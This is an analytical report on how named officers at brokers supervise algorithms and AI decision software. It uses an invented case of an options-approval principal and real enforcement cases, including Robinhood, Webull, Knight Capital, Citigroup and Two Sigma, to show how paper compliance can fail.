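### Three levels of knowledge

It helps to separate the kinds of knowledge that phrases such as "general understanding" combine. The options-approval model can illustrate them.

A person with *code knowledge* can examine the software to find out how it produces a result. A data scientist might find, for example, that the model treats a blank income field as the average income of all applicants. Learning to do this usually takes years.

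*Working knowledge* means knowing a system's inputs, its limits and how it tends to fail. A principal with working knowledge knows that the model uses customers' stated income and experience, and that it has no data on their debts elsewhere. She also knows that the firm trained it on customers who joined while share prices were rising. She can predict that it will approve too many people who exaggerate their experience. ASIC's "rationale, risks and rules" describes roughly this level of knowledge. A capable principal could probably learn this in a few days from someone who knows the model.

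The least demanding level is *escalation knowledge*, which means knowing whom to ask and when to stop the system. Suppose the model normally approves 70% of applications. An executive with escalation knowledge would recognize that a rise to 85% in a day needs an explanation. She would also know which data scientist to call and that she can suspend automatic approvals without consulting the sales department.

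Knowing the code helps less with AI systems than with conventional software. A programmer can follow a fixed rule from input to output, but can't tell from a large model's code why it gave a customer a particular answer. ASIC's consultation paper says that even the creators of AI-driven trading algorithms can find them hard to understand. People learn how such systems fail mainly by testing them on cases and studying the mistakes. A principal can take part in that work without being able to program, so working knowledge of an AI system may be nearly as useful as knowledge of its code.

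### Which officer needs which level?

Anyone who reviews individual decisions needs a working knowledge of the system. The options principal has to know which mistakes the model typically makes and what information is missing before she can check for those mistakes and compensate for the gaps. She needs to know options at least as well as she knows the model, but she doesn't need to read its code.

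The trader in charge of an algorithm needs more detailed working knowledge because he has less time to decide. He must be able to tell within seconds, without calling a developer, whether a burst of orders is a fault or a normal response to a busy market. He also needs the authority to use the kill function before he is certain.

The person who authorises a new algorithm or a material change needs working knowledge of the system and a technical reviewer who knows the code. Suppose a developer reports that an updated algorithm passed all 400 tests. Someone with working knowledge might ask whether any test covered a day when trading stopped halfway through. The technical reviewer could then confirm that any such test used the version the firm planned to release.

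Compliance officers should also have working knowledge of the systems that could do the most harm. Knowing whom to call might satisfy a generous reading of Article 2, but an officer who knows only that will depend on the traders to tell her that something is wrong. The FCA found that compliance staff with limited technical knowledge had limited ability to challenge what the traders did, which supports the higher standard.

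The level of knowledge an executive needs should depend more on what they do than on their title. A responsible officer in Hong Kong who directly supervises a small trading desk needs working knowledge of its algorithms. A British senior manager in charge of 200 algorithms can't know every one that well. Escalation knowledge is enough for most of them, but the manager should have working knowledge of the few that could bankrupt the firm or harm thousands of clients.

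At least one person must understand the system's code. If the firm bought the system, that person may work for the supplier, but the contract should let the firm reach them quickly and require them to answer its questions. A helpline that replies within two working days is too slow when an algorithm is losing money.

### Can the accountable executive be non-technical?

There are good reasons not to require an accountable executive to understand code. Executives already answer for tax, law and accounting without being experts in all three. An engineer promoted because she understands the trading software may know little about clients, capital or staff, and her technical knowledge will go out of date once she stops using it. An executive who did not build the system may also find it easier to shut it down. If the rules required programmers, firms would have fewer candidates and might appoint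 someone who could read the code but couldn't overrule the head of trading.

This argument holds only if the executive gets expert advice that is independent of the people who built the system or profit from it. Suppose the head of a robo-advice business asks whether the software treats older customers fairly. The developer may sincerely say yes because he tested it on the cases he thought of. The executive can't check the code, so she can't tell which cases he missed. An expert from the risk department or another company can test different cases and loses nothing by reporting failures.

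A named officer who takes independent advice still needs to know the system. Company law offers a comparison, although it concerns directors rather than supervisors of algorithms. In 2011 an Australian court examined the conduct of the directors of Centro, a property group that had reported about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The directors had relied on their managers and outside auditors. The court held that they could take advice, but still had to read and understand the accounts themselves and apply their own knowledge of the company. Australian law also presumes that a director's reliance on an expert is reasonable if, among other conditions, the director has independently assessed the advice.

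An executive could apply the same standard to an algorithm. She need not repeat the expert's tests, but she should know enough about the business to notice when the expert's conclusion doesn't fit it. If the expert reports that the robo-adviser is safe for all customers, and she knows that a third of them are retired, she should ask how many retired customers the tests included. She needs no technical skill to see that, if the answer is none, the tests don't support the conclusion.

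Choosing the expert is harder for the officer. Someone who can't judge an algorithm may also struggle to judge a person who claims to understand it, and a confident expert can be wrong. She can reduce this risk by asking two people who don't work together to each predict how the software will handle a difficult case before anyone runs it. If their predictions differ, at least one of them doesn't understand the system as well as he thought.

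Many executives may not yet be ready to use such advice. Mondaq's *AI Governance*, a legal commentary on letters from Australian regulators, warns that directors and compliance officers often lack the technical literacy to question the AI systems they rely on. In late 2025 APRA, which supervises Australian banks, insurers and pension funds, reviewed how large institutions managed AI and found that technical literacy lagged behind their use of it. APRA did not examine independent brokers or robo-advisers, but smaller firms are unlikely to find experts more easily.

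The named officer must also be able to act on expert advice. If an independent expert warns on Friday that a trading algorithm may fail when markets reopen on Monday, the officer needs the authority to keep it switched off, even if the head of trading disagrees and the expert cannot prove that it will fail.

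## How can an officer comply on paper without overseeing anything?

An officer can follow every instruction in the firm's manual, sign only true statements and still have no effect on what the software does. A year in the work of Karen Doyle, an officer at a US broker, shows how this can happen. Doyle and the broker are invented, but the rules she works under are real.

Doyle is a registered principal who has passed the examinations for supervising options business but has no technical training. Her firm rents a model that scores each application to trade options and recommends which to approve. No customer can trade options until Doyle accepts the recommendation, and she accepts about 300 a day.

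### Doyle's year

In January the firm designates Doyle as a supervising principal. Rule 3110 requires a registered principal for each type of business, and the firm meets that requirement by listing her name and the date in its supervisory manual. The firm chose the model she is supposed to oversee a year earlier, when someone else had the job. Doyle knows what customers should understand before they sell options, but nobody has shown her what information the model uses.

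The compliance department then drafts two pages of written procedures. They require Doyle to review each recommendation, the supplier to validate the model every year, and the firm to reassess it whenever the supplier releases a new version. In an update on its review of options account opening, FINRA mentions checking applications for completeness as part of due diligence, so the procedures add an automatic check for blank fields. Doyle signs the pages and the firm files them. She can see that they cover changes to the model, but she has no reason to notice that they omit changes to the application form that supplies its data.

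The supplier's validation report arrives in March. FINRA's rules don't prescribe what it must contain, so the firm borrows from the regulator's advice on generative AI. *AI In The Crosshairs* (Young, 2026) quotes FINRA as recommending "robust testing" and "comprehensive documentation", and *FINRA's Annual Guidance Spotlights AI And Cyber Risk Management And Governance* (Betancourt, 2026) lists checks on suppliers among the same recommendations. The supplier's 60-page report shows that the model agreed with experienced principals on 94% of 50,000 past applications. Doyle reads the summary and ticks a box marked "received and reviewed". All 50,000 applicants had stated an income, because the app required one. The report doesn't mention this, since nobody at the supplier thought it mattered.

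In April the marketing team finds that many applicants give up at the income question, so it makes the question optional. When someone skips it, the firm's own software fills in the average income of past applicants, $85,000, and passes the application to the model. About one approval in 200 now goes to a customer who skipped the question and earns far too little for the trading the firm has allowed. The procedures don't require a reassessment, because the supplier has released no new version. The check for blank fields doesn't catch the skipped answers, because the software has already filled them in.

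Every month Doyle receives a dashboard showing the number of applications, the approval rate, the average income and the processing time. Rule 3110 does not list what a principal's reports should contain, and minutes showing that she discussed the dashboard are decent evidence that she monitors the model. Doyle cannot detect the fault from the average income, because replacing a missing answer with the average hardly changes the average. The approval rate rises from 70% to 71%, which the marketing team attributes to better advertising.

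FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-15* reminds firms that Rule 2360 requires continuing supervisory reviews of options accounts as well as initial approval. Doyle's firm has her reread 100 files a quarter against a checklist, which she initials. Between April and December she rereads 300, so there is a 78% chance that at least one belongs to a customer who skipped the question and should have been refused. She can't catch this fault because the file shows $85,000, and she would still miss it if she read ten times as many files.

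One safeguard catches the fault. According to InnReg's *FINRA Rule 2360 Explained*, a firm must have each customer verify their financial information within 15 days of approval. Doyle's firm emails customers their details and asks them to reply if anything is wrong. Eleven customers reply that they never claimed to earn $85,000. The help desk corrects each record and closes the request, but nobody tells Doyle because the procedures treat corrections as routine.

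In December a colleague tests her work under FINRA Rule 3120, which requires designated principals to "test and verify" the firm's supervisory procedures. He samples 50 of her approvals and finds an electronic signature on each, dated before the customer's first trade. His report to senior management lists no exceptions. The chief executive then meets the chief compliance officer for an hour and signs the annual certificate. By then, the firm has used an income it made up to give about 280 people permission to trade options.

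The firm may well have broken the law. An examiner who found the made-up incomes could argue that Doyle approved accounts without learning the essential facts about customers that Rule 2360 requires, and that a reasonably designed system would not have let this continue for nine months. But to find them, the examiner would have to compare the files with what customers typed into the app, and everything the firm shows him is in order.

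### What does the chief executive certify?

Doyle's year ends with a certificate worded by FINRA. Under FINRA's *3130. Annual Certification of Compliance and Supervisory Processes*, the chief executive states that the firm "has in place processes" to establish, maintain and review policies and procedures reasonably designed to achieve compliance, modify them as business and rules change, and test them periodically. He also states that he has met the chief compliance officer in the past 12 months, that a report documents the processes, and that he has consulted colleagues and advisers "to the extent deemed appropriate".

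Under the notes to the rule, the signatory also certifies "only as to having processes in place", and the report behind the certificate "need not contain any conclusions" that those processes produced. Suppose Doyle's colleague had found that half the approvals lacked a signature. The firm would have to include that finding in its separate Rule 3120 report to senior management, but could leave it out of the report supporting the certificate, and the certificate could still be accurate.

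The SEC requires a stronger statement from brokers with direct access to an exchange. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires the chief executive to certify each year that the firm's risk controls and supervisory procedures "comply with paragraphs (b) and (c)" of the rule, and that the firm carried out its annual review. Those paragraphs call for controls reasonably designed, for example, to reject orders that exceed a credit limit or have an obviously wrong price or size.

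| | FINRA Rule 3130 | SEC Rule 15c3-5(e) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Processes behind all the firm's compliance policies and supervisory procedures | Risk controls and supervisory procedures for market access |
| Main claim | The processes exist | The controls and procedures comply with the rule |
| Claim about review | The firm has a process for periodic testing | The firm conducted the annual review |
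| Steps the signatory must take | Meet the chief compliance officer, review a report and consult others as appropriate | None specified |

Suppose a programmer sets the cap on a single order at 10 million shares instead of 10,000, and the annual review misses it. The chief executive can truthfully sign the FINRA certificate, because the firm has a process for testing its controls. The SEC certificate is probably false, because a cap that high does not stop mistaken orders. The SEC faulted Knight Capital for certifying under the SEC's rule only that processes existed.

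Even so, a chief executive can sign the stronger certificate without understanding the controls. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes periodic testing as the basis for the certificate, so in practice he relies on the testers. Also, the SEC's rule deals with orders on their way to a market and hardly addresses whether Doyle's model approves the right customers.

In its October 2026 policy agenda, FINRA describes its planned amendment to the Rule 3130 certificate only as a change to the annual deadline. The agenda also lists guidance on AI tools as still in preparation.

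### Why did nobody notice?

Several things went wrong at Doyle's firm at once, and they would need different remedies.

An examiner can inspect only what a firm has kept. Signatures, dates and minutes last for years, but they don't show how much attention Doyle gave a file. Rules therefore tend to require proof that somebody carried out a procedure. For example, FINRA's proposal to relax the advance approval of advertising would require firms to retain evidence that they had carried out their new procedures, according to Mondaq's *FINRA Proposes Risk-Based Overhaul Of Rule 2210 Communications Review*. If Doyle's firm spends $50,000 on better record-keeping, its next examination will go more smoothly, but the examiner may not see any difference if the firm spends the money on telephone calls to customers instead.

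The certificate doesn't fill this gap, because it concerns processes. A board member who reads that the firm tests its procedures may easily assume that the procedures work.

Doyle's information also comes from the people she is supposed to oversee. The supplier wrote the validation report, and the team that runs the app chose the figures on the dashboard. Neither set out to mislead her. The app team reports volume and speed because it uses those figures to manage its own work, and it cared about the number of skipped questions only as a sign that the new form was working.

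Delegation made this worse, because each person had a sensible reason to rely on someone else. The chief executive relied on the compliance officer, who relied on the December test. The tester relied on Doyle's signatures, and Doyle relied on the supplier. The supplier's contract, like many such contracts, made the customer responsible for the accuracy of the model's input data, but nobody in the chain had the job of checking where the incomes came from.

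An officer may also have too many decisions to review properly. Doyle has four hours a day for her 300 approvals, or 48 seconds each, so she cannot stop to call an applicant.

Finally, stopping the software costs money. Suppose a new options customer brings in $200 a year. If Doyle suspends approvals for two weeks to investigate the rise from 70% to 71%, 3,000 applicants will have to wait, and the firm could lose $600,000 of annual revenue if they all go elsewhere. She would have to justify the suspension to the head of the retail business with one figure from a dashboard, whereas nobody would ask her to justify letting the software run.

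More time would not have helped with this fault, because Doyle would have seen the same $85,000 even with five minutes for each file. A monthly count of skipped questions, supplied by someone outside the app team, would probably have exposed the problem even at 48 seconds a file. More time would help with a student who claims 20 years of trading experience, because the clue is already on the screen and Doyle needs time to follow it up.

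### An approval that FINRA abolished

Doyle's firm is only an illustration, but FINRA has described a similar weakness in one of its own rules. When an investment adviser buys 10,000 shares for 40 clients in a single order, the broker needs to know how many shares belong to each client. An adviser who waits to see whether the price rises can give the profitable trades to favoured clients, which is called cherry-picking. Rule 4515, which dates from 2002, required a principal to approve the division of such an order if the adviser's instructions arrived after the day of the trade, and to record the essential facts behind the approval.

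In July 2026, FINRA (2026) asked the SEC for permission to drop this approval, calling it "of limited value" in finding the abuses it was meant to catch. A principal would be seeing the division for the first time, "without a benchmark", and would have to judge each instruction in isolation. Cherry-picking shows up only as a pattern over time, so a principal could read every late instruction carefully and still miss an adviser who had repeatedly favoured the same client.

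The SEC agreed to the change on 2 September, and it took effect on 16 November. In *SEC Greenlights Rule Change on Bulk Investment Adviser Orders Approval*, FINRA again referred to the "limited utility" of the approval in an automated environment.

FINRA considered having principals approve the allocations afterwards, but rejected this because firms might then have to reverse trades. It now relies on advisers' duties to their clients, SEC examinations, and a ban on brokers knowingly helping with improper allocations, among other rules. The ban is a weak substitute for approval if the broker never studies an adviser's pattern of allocations, because it applies only when the broker knows they are improper.

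FINRA based its conclusion on what a principal can see, and gave no count of the abuses that principals had caught or missed. It also wanted to remove a manual step that slowed automated processing, so it had a reason to take a low view of the approval. The step affected few trades. About 1.5% of share allocations in the year to October 2025 came after the trade date, and that count included other kinds of allocation. Account approval also differs, because Doyle can recognise some faults from a single file. Still, FINRA's two objections apply to much of her work, because she sees one customer at a time and has no independent figures to compare with the model's output.

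### Theories of compliance for show

Scholars described similar behaviour long before firms used AI. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that were vague about what compliance required. Many created equal-opportunity offices and written policies, which showed attention to the law whether or not they changed who got hired or promoted. She later argued that courts came to accept such structures as evidence of compliance, so employers in effect helped define what the law required.

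This explains Doyle's dashboard and the supplier's report fairly well. "Reasonably designed" is vague, so if most brokers file a supplier's report, an examiner may come to regard filing one as reasonable. It explains her signature less well, because FINRA's rules require that symbol and the firm did not invent it.

Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, put more weight on firms' self-interest. Her *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) argues that American law reduces a firm's liability if it has an internal compliance programme, despite little evidence that such programmes reduced misconduct. This gives firms a reason to set up programmes that only appear effective, since these cost less than programmes that work.

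Nobody at Doyle's firm made that calculation. People there would presumably correct the incomes as soon as they understood the 11 emails, whereas a firm that wanted only the appearance of oversight would look for reasons to wait. An examiner could tell the two firms apart this way, but only after someone had found a fault. Krawiec's theory better fits firms whose managers know that a review is ineffective and keep it because it is cheap.

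Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) comes closest to describing Doyle's situation in December. Power, a professor of accounting, examined the spread of auditing in Britain and observed that auditors increasingly checked an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself. Organisations responded by making themselves easy to audit, and the audits reassured people. At Doyle's firm, she checks applications, her colleague checks that she signed them, and the chief executive certifies that the firm has a process for such checks. Each is a step further from the customer than the last. Power's argument is mainly an interpretation, though, and he gives no figure for how often audits miss what matters.

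*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) applies the same suspicion to AI, comparing the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. The paper traces the phrase to remotely controlled machines, where the operator receives information back from the machine and sends new instructions. Decision software usually doesn't send results back to the person approving its decisions, so Doyle sends out 300 approvals a day and never learns which customers lost their savings.

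When a firm claims human oversight, Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person has and what evidence supports the claim. Suppose Doyle's firm advertises that a qualified principal reviews every options application. The statement is true, and Doyle is in the loop even by Baum and Laux's stricter definition, which counts a mandatory sign-off "however routine". But a customer would reasonably take the advertisement to mean that someone had checked his income.

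Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, went further. He argued, in a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, that such policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and to avoid accountability for the harm. Part of this fits Doyle's case closely, because her firm could not lawfully open options accounts without a principal's approval and so needs her signature to use the model. But Green was writing about government agencies. A broker cannot avoid accountability as easily, because FINRA can penalise the firm whether or not a person signed, though that does not settle whether Doyle herself would be blamed.

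Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, add that regulations assume people are capable of oversight but provide no way for them to develop that ability. Doyle's training covered options and securities rules, as her examinations required.

None of these works measures how many officers are in Doyle's position. The wording of the certificates and FINRA's judgement of one approval are on record, but how the causes combine in her firm is inferred from the rules and from research on other organisations. *Humanwashing* contains no data of its own, but it proposes surveying how often reviewers override AI and closely observing their daily work. Such a study inside brokers would provide much better evidence than an invented year.

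### What do paper duties achieve?

Once someone discovered the fault, the firm could use the same records that made Doyle's supervision look sound to find every account it had approved since April, compare each with the customer's original answers, and contact the people affected. If the software had opened the accounts without keeping files, the firm might never learn which customers were affected.

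Naming an officer also means an examiner has someone to question. He can ask Doyle why average income hardly moved all year, and if she can't answer, he learns something that wasn't in the files. FINRA's Steve Randich expects accountable people to become more important as AI agents act more autonomously, according to IT Brew.

Some evidence from the field Edelman studied suggests that giving a person responsibility changes results. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) examined diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces. Those that assigned responsibility for progress, through dedicated staff, committees or formal plans, made broader gains in the diversity of their managers than those that relied on training. But progress in those workplaces was easy to count, while nobody at Doyle's firm counts how many of the approvals she is responsible for were wrong.

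The certificates also have some practical effect. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* reports an SEC estimate that about 500 brokers each spend some 160 hours a year complying with the market access rule, so the signature reflects at least some work. FINRA Rule 3130 requires participants in the annual meeting to identify and address significant compliance problems. It violates FINRA's rules for the chief executive to sign the certificate if the chief compliance officer has concluded that it lacks an adequate basis. A compliance officer who wants money for better checks can therefore refuse to support the certificate until she gets the money.

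Some firms do more than the rules require without such pressure. In the FCA's 2025 review, for example, compliance staff at some firms questioned developers about new algorithms. Doyle's firm could have done something similar at almost no cost by having the help desk email her whenever a customer corrected an income figure. She would probably have understood the problem after a few of these emails.

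## What happened at firms where supervision failed?

Doyle's firm is invented, but regulators have penalised real firms for similar failures of supervision. At two trading apps, software approved customers for options trading. At Knight Capital, a faulty program traded out of control, and at Citigroup, a trader clicked past hundreds of warnings. Two Sigma knew about weaknesses in its models for years before it fixed them.

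These cases can show how supervision fails, but not how often. Regulators usually investigate after customers complain or a firm loses a lot of money, so their orders contain little about the many days when a reviewer caught a fault in time. The firms also settled, so no court has tested the findings. In the United States, a firm usually settles without admitting or denying them. Citigroup's London business did not dispute what the British regulators found, according to Foot Anstey's *Enforcement Watch*.

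### Options accounts at Robinhood and Webull

Robinhood began offering options in December 2017. Programs the firm called "option account approval bots" decided which customers could trade options, and FINRA found in 2021 that principals had exercised only limited oversight. The bots often approved people whose answers were inconsistent or illogical. Thousands of the customers they approved did not meet Robinhood's criteria or had red flags in their accounts.

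Doyle looked at each application, whereas Robinhood's process seems to have been closer to having no human in the loop. FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million. Those sums also covered other failings, including misleading information for customers and poor supervision of the technology behind its basic services, so it is unknown how much of the money was for the options failures alone.

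Webull, a rival app, had a similar problem soon afterwards. FINRA (2023) found that it had not exercised reasonable due diligence on options customers from December 2019, when it first offered options, to July 2021. Its software did not compare a new application with what the customer had told the firm before, according to InvestmentNews' *Trading app fined $3M for letting youngsters trade options spreads* (2023). If a student said in March that he had never traded an option, and in April that he had traded them for years, the software would have used only the April answer. Webull approved more than 2,500 customers under 21 for options spreads, which combine two or more options in one trade. It paid a $3 million fine, partly for failures to handle and report customers' complaints.

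Webull had grown very fast. Its customers had opened 6.2 million accounts by January 2022, according to an order by the Massachusetts Securities Division. The firm had about 75 registered representatives when it settled with FINRA the following year. If one customer in ten had applied for options, and a principal had spent three minutes on each application, the reviews would have taken about eight people working full time for two years. That would have been a large expense for a firm of Webull's size, but not an impossible one.

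A program can compare two forms from the same customer instantly and without fatigue, so having the principals read more forms was not the obvious remedy. With a program making the comparisons, the principals could have spent their time on the customers whose answers had changed, some of whom would have had a good explanation.

FINRA penalised Robinhood again in 2025, fining two of the group's firms $26 million and ordering $3.75 million in restitution. It found that the firms lacked a reasonable supervisory system in several areas, including trade reporting and posts by paid social media influencers. This case shows less than the 2021 one about how people reviewed an automated decision.

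### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order-routing program, SMARS, received large "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled each parent. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the firm's collapse to a routine update of this program.

Knight wrote code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, which was due to open on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed from its servers. Power Peg had relied on a counter to detect when a parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The new code also reused the switch that had once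 turned Power Peg on.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the installation, because Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to do so.

When customers' orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the switch started Power Peg, which could no longer detect when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept sending orders to the market. From 212 customer orders, the router produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop it, by which time the firm had bought $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

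#### What could Knight's staff have seen?

The first warning came at 8:01 that morning, before any of these trades, when an internal system began emailing a group of employees about an error labeled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

Staff had an hour and a half to act on the messages, which is a long time in algorithmic trading, and the SEC called the messages a potential opportunity to find and fix the problem. The opportunity was only potential because the emails named a function that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier. An employee who had joined since then could have read all 97 without knowing what they meant. Somebody would have had to ask a programmer why the router's messages referred to Power Peg.

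After the market opened, senior staff noticed that something was wrong because large positions were building up in an account that Knight used to hold trades it could not match to an order. The firm had set a $2 million limit on this account but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, so the person watching had to remember it. The screen also generated no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy, as it was that morning. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell which system was responsible.

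Knight then left its technology team to look for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. The firm had no procedure for when to disconnect it. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers still held the old code, so further orders set off Power Peg there as well. Stopping the router first would have been much safer, because a kill function works even when nobody knows what has gone wrong.

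#### The reviews and the certificate

Knight had reviewed its controls under the SEC's market access rule during the previous year. Its compliance department asked the business and technology staff which controls existed and confirmed that these worked as intended. The reviewers did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. They also disagreed about whether certain procedures required them to evaluate the firm's controls or only to identify them.

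Knight had a smaller accident in October 2011 that gave it reason to check its systems more closely. One of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to quote prices on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added a line to a checklist, but it did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders for other reasons.

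Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate in March 2012. It stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC found that this wording was an unintentional drafting error. The chief executive did not notice it and believed he was certifying that the controls complied. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates with a similar error, and they also believed that the firm complied.

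The SEC treated the wording of the chief executive's certification as a separate violation, but correct wording would not have prevented the failure at Knight. He would presumably have signed the correct version too, since he thought it was true. He needed someone to tell him that the reviews had never covered the router.

Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The payment was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost. According to NYU's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the SEC also censured the firm, issued a cease-and-desist order and required it to hire an independent consultant. In the SEC's view, a written procedure for "a simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented the episode.

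### A trader and 711 warnings at Citigroup

The orders that ruined Knight did not need anyone's approval. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities business sent a mistaken order, even though doing so took several clicks.

The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million to offset the risk of a client's trade. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the tool traders could use to work out a basket's contents was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the firm's order system. The system accepted either a value in dollars or a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

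The trader then checked the value of the basket and saw −58,000,000, roughly the number they expected. That field normally multiplied the units by the index price, but the price feed was down and the software had used −1 instead. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value, but the trader did not check them.

A pop-up then displayed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Reading them at five seconds each would have taken almost an hour. Some concerned *hard blocks*, limits that a trader cannot override, and these stopped $248 billion of the basket automatically. Most concerned *soft blocks*, which the trader could dismiss all at once. The trader dismissed them without scrolling through the list.

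Even a trader who scrolled to the end might not have understood the mistake. The warning about the basket's total size was at the bottom, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms. Because the price feed was missing, the warning gave no figure and displayed only a message that the software could not find one.

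A final confirmation box showed the true value of what remained, about $196 billion, or more than 3,000 times the intended trade, but the trader clicked "OK". The regulators do not explain why. The trader had already checked the order once and seen a number that looked right, so may not have expected the next box to show anything new.

#### The people who were meant to be watching

Citigroup also had people on the loop. Eight minutes before the pop-up appeared, the desk that monitored orders from the firm's own traders handed its duties to another desk because of scheduled leave. The second desk usually monitored clients' orders.

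Within six seconds of the order's arrival, the system produced 284 alerts, one for each individual order above $25 million. The display linked all of them to a single desk and trader, but the covering desk did not escalate any. As European share prices fell, its staff called other trading desks and checked newswires to find the cause. They were also answering clients' questions about the drop, and did not at first connect it with their own firm.

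A separate team monitored trading for signs of a disorderly market. Its software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, so the team saw only a small part of the problem. It emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the order had ended. When nobody replied, it waited four hours to follow up.

At 9:07 the trader opened another system, which showed the desk's overall risk, expecting to see a position of about $1.1 billion in one direction. It showed $800 million in the other direction and was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order, discovered the error and cancelled the order at 9:10, after several attempts. By then, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares had fallen just over 4% within five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million.

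The trader missed the error in a list of 711 warnings but caught it from one figure on another screen. That figure did not depend on the failed price feed, and the trader had a specific number in mind to compare it with. It also helped that the trading algorithm released the orders gradually over the day. If it had sent them all immediately, there might have been little left to cancel 14 minutes later.

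#### Warnings that the firm already ignored

The FCA concluded that the most important missing control was a hard block on baskets above a set total value. Citigroup had applied one to its equivalent desk in New York since 2013, but not to the London desk. During the market turmoil of March 2020, the covering desk had also loosened a control that suspended trading in a share when its price moved too far. It raised the threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody had reviewed the change since.

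Citigroup had plenty of notice that its traders did not take the pop-ups seriously. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that nobody in the European business was monitoring whether traders had good reasons to override soft blocks, including those in the system involved in 2022. Three months later, a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up that contained a relevant warning, and the firm made a small loss. The trader explained that problems with market data and price limits often triggered the pop-up. Such frequent alerts are likely to cause approval fatigue.

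The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018. It fined the firm £33.9 million for failings over four years, and the FCA fined it a further £27.8 million. Both fines include a 30% discount for settling.

Within two weeks of the trade, Citigroup had set a hard block of $4 billion per basket for the London desk and cut the limit for a single order within a basket from $2 billion to $250 million. These limits would have stopped the order of 2 May. A mistaken basket of $3 billion, about 50 times what the trader intended, could pass the basket limit, so the firm still needs warnings that traders will read.

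### Known weaknesses at Two Sigma

The other firms failed to notice a fault in time. Two Sigma, a New York investment adviser that relies heavily on computer models, knew about its problem and left it unresolved.

The SEC (2025) charged two of the group's companies with breaching their duties to clients by failing to reasonably address known vulnerabilities in their investment models. Too many people could alter values that the models used in live trading. Employees knew of the vulnerabilities by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. During that time, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led the firm to make investments for clients that it would not otherwise have made.

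Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts during the SEC's investigation and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. The SEC also found that the firm had failed to supervise the employee and, separately, had broken a whistleblower protection rule.

Reviewing individual trades more carefully might not have exposed the changes. A model that has started to choose slightly different shares still produces orders of normal size at normal prices, which an order-size limit would not block. The firm needed to control who could change a model and to compare the version in use with the approved version. Both are ordinary tasks for software and don't require anyone to judge whether a trade is wise.

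The SEC's announcement does not explain why more than four years passed. The people who saw the weakness may have lacked the authority to have it fixed, in which case a named officer with power over the models would help. Or managers with that authority may have known about the weakness but thought other work more urgent. Naming one of them would then help only if that officer had a reason to act sooner.

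### What was missing in each case?

The table divides the Knight and Citigroup cases into stages because different people had a chance to intervene at each stage. The middle column is an interpretation of the regulators' findings, since they did not classify the causes this way.

| Case and stage | What the reviewer lacked | A control that could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, account approval | Principals did little reviewing | A principal's review of inconsistent applications |
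| Webull, account approval | Information: the software ignored earlier answers | Automatic comparison of a customer's answers |
| Knight, installation | There was no reviewer | A second technician's check |
| Knight, before the market opened | Information that staff would recognise as a warning | An alert with a person assigned to answer it |
| Knight, during trading | Time, information about the source, and instructions to disconnect | An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure |
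| Citigroup, order entry | Clear information, though the true value was on the screen | A hard block on the value of the basket |
| Citigroup, monitoring | Probably familiarity with the alerts | Alerts that reached someone trained to act on them |
| Two Sigma, model changes | Not knowledge of the weakness; possibly authority or will | Restricted access to the models |

The most common problem was the information staff received. Knight and Citigroup both produced many messages, but a single message stating what was wrong would have helped their staff more. In practice, 711 warnings help a reviewer about as much as none. Firms can easily make this worse after an accident by adding another warning.

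Lack of time only partly explains these failures. Knight's staff had little time once the router had started, but they had an hour and a half before that. The regulators do not suggest that Citigroup's trader had only seconds to act, and Two Sigma had years to act. It is also hard to find a clear case where staff lacked authority. The Citigroup trader, for example, could have cancelled the whole basket from the pop-up with one click.

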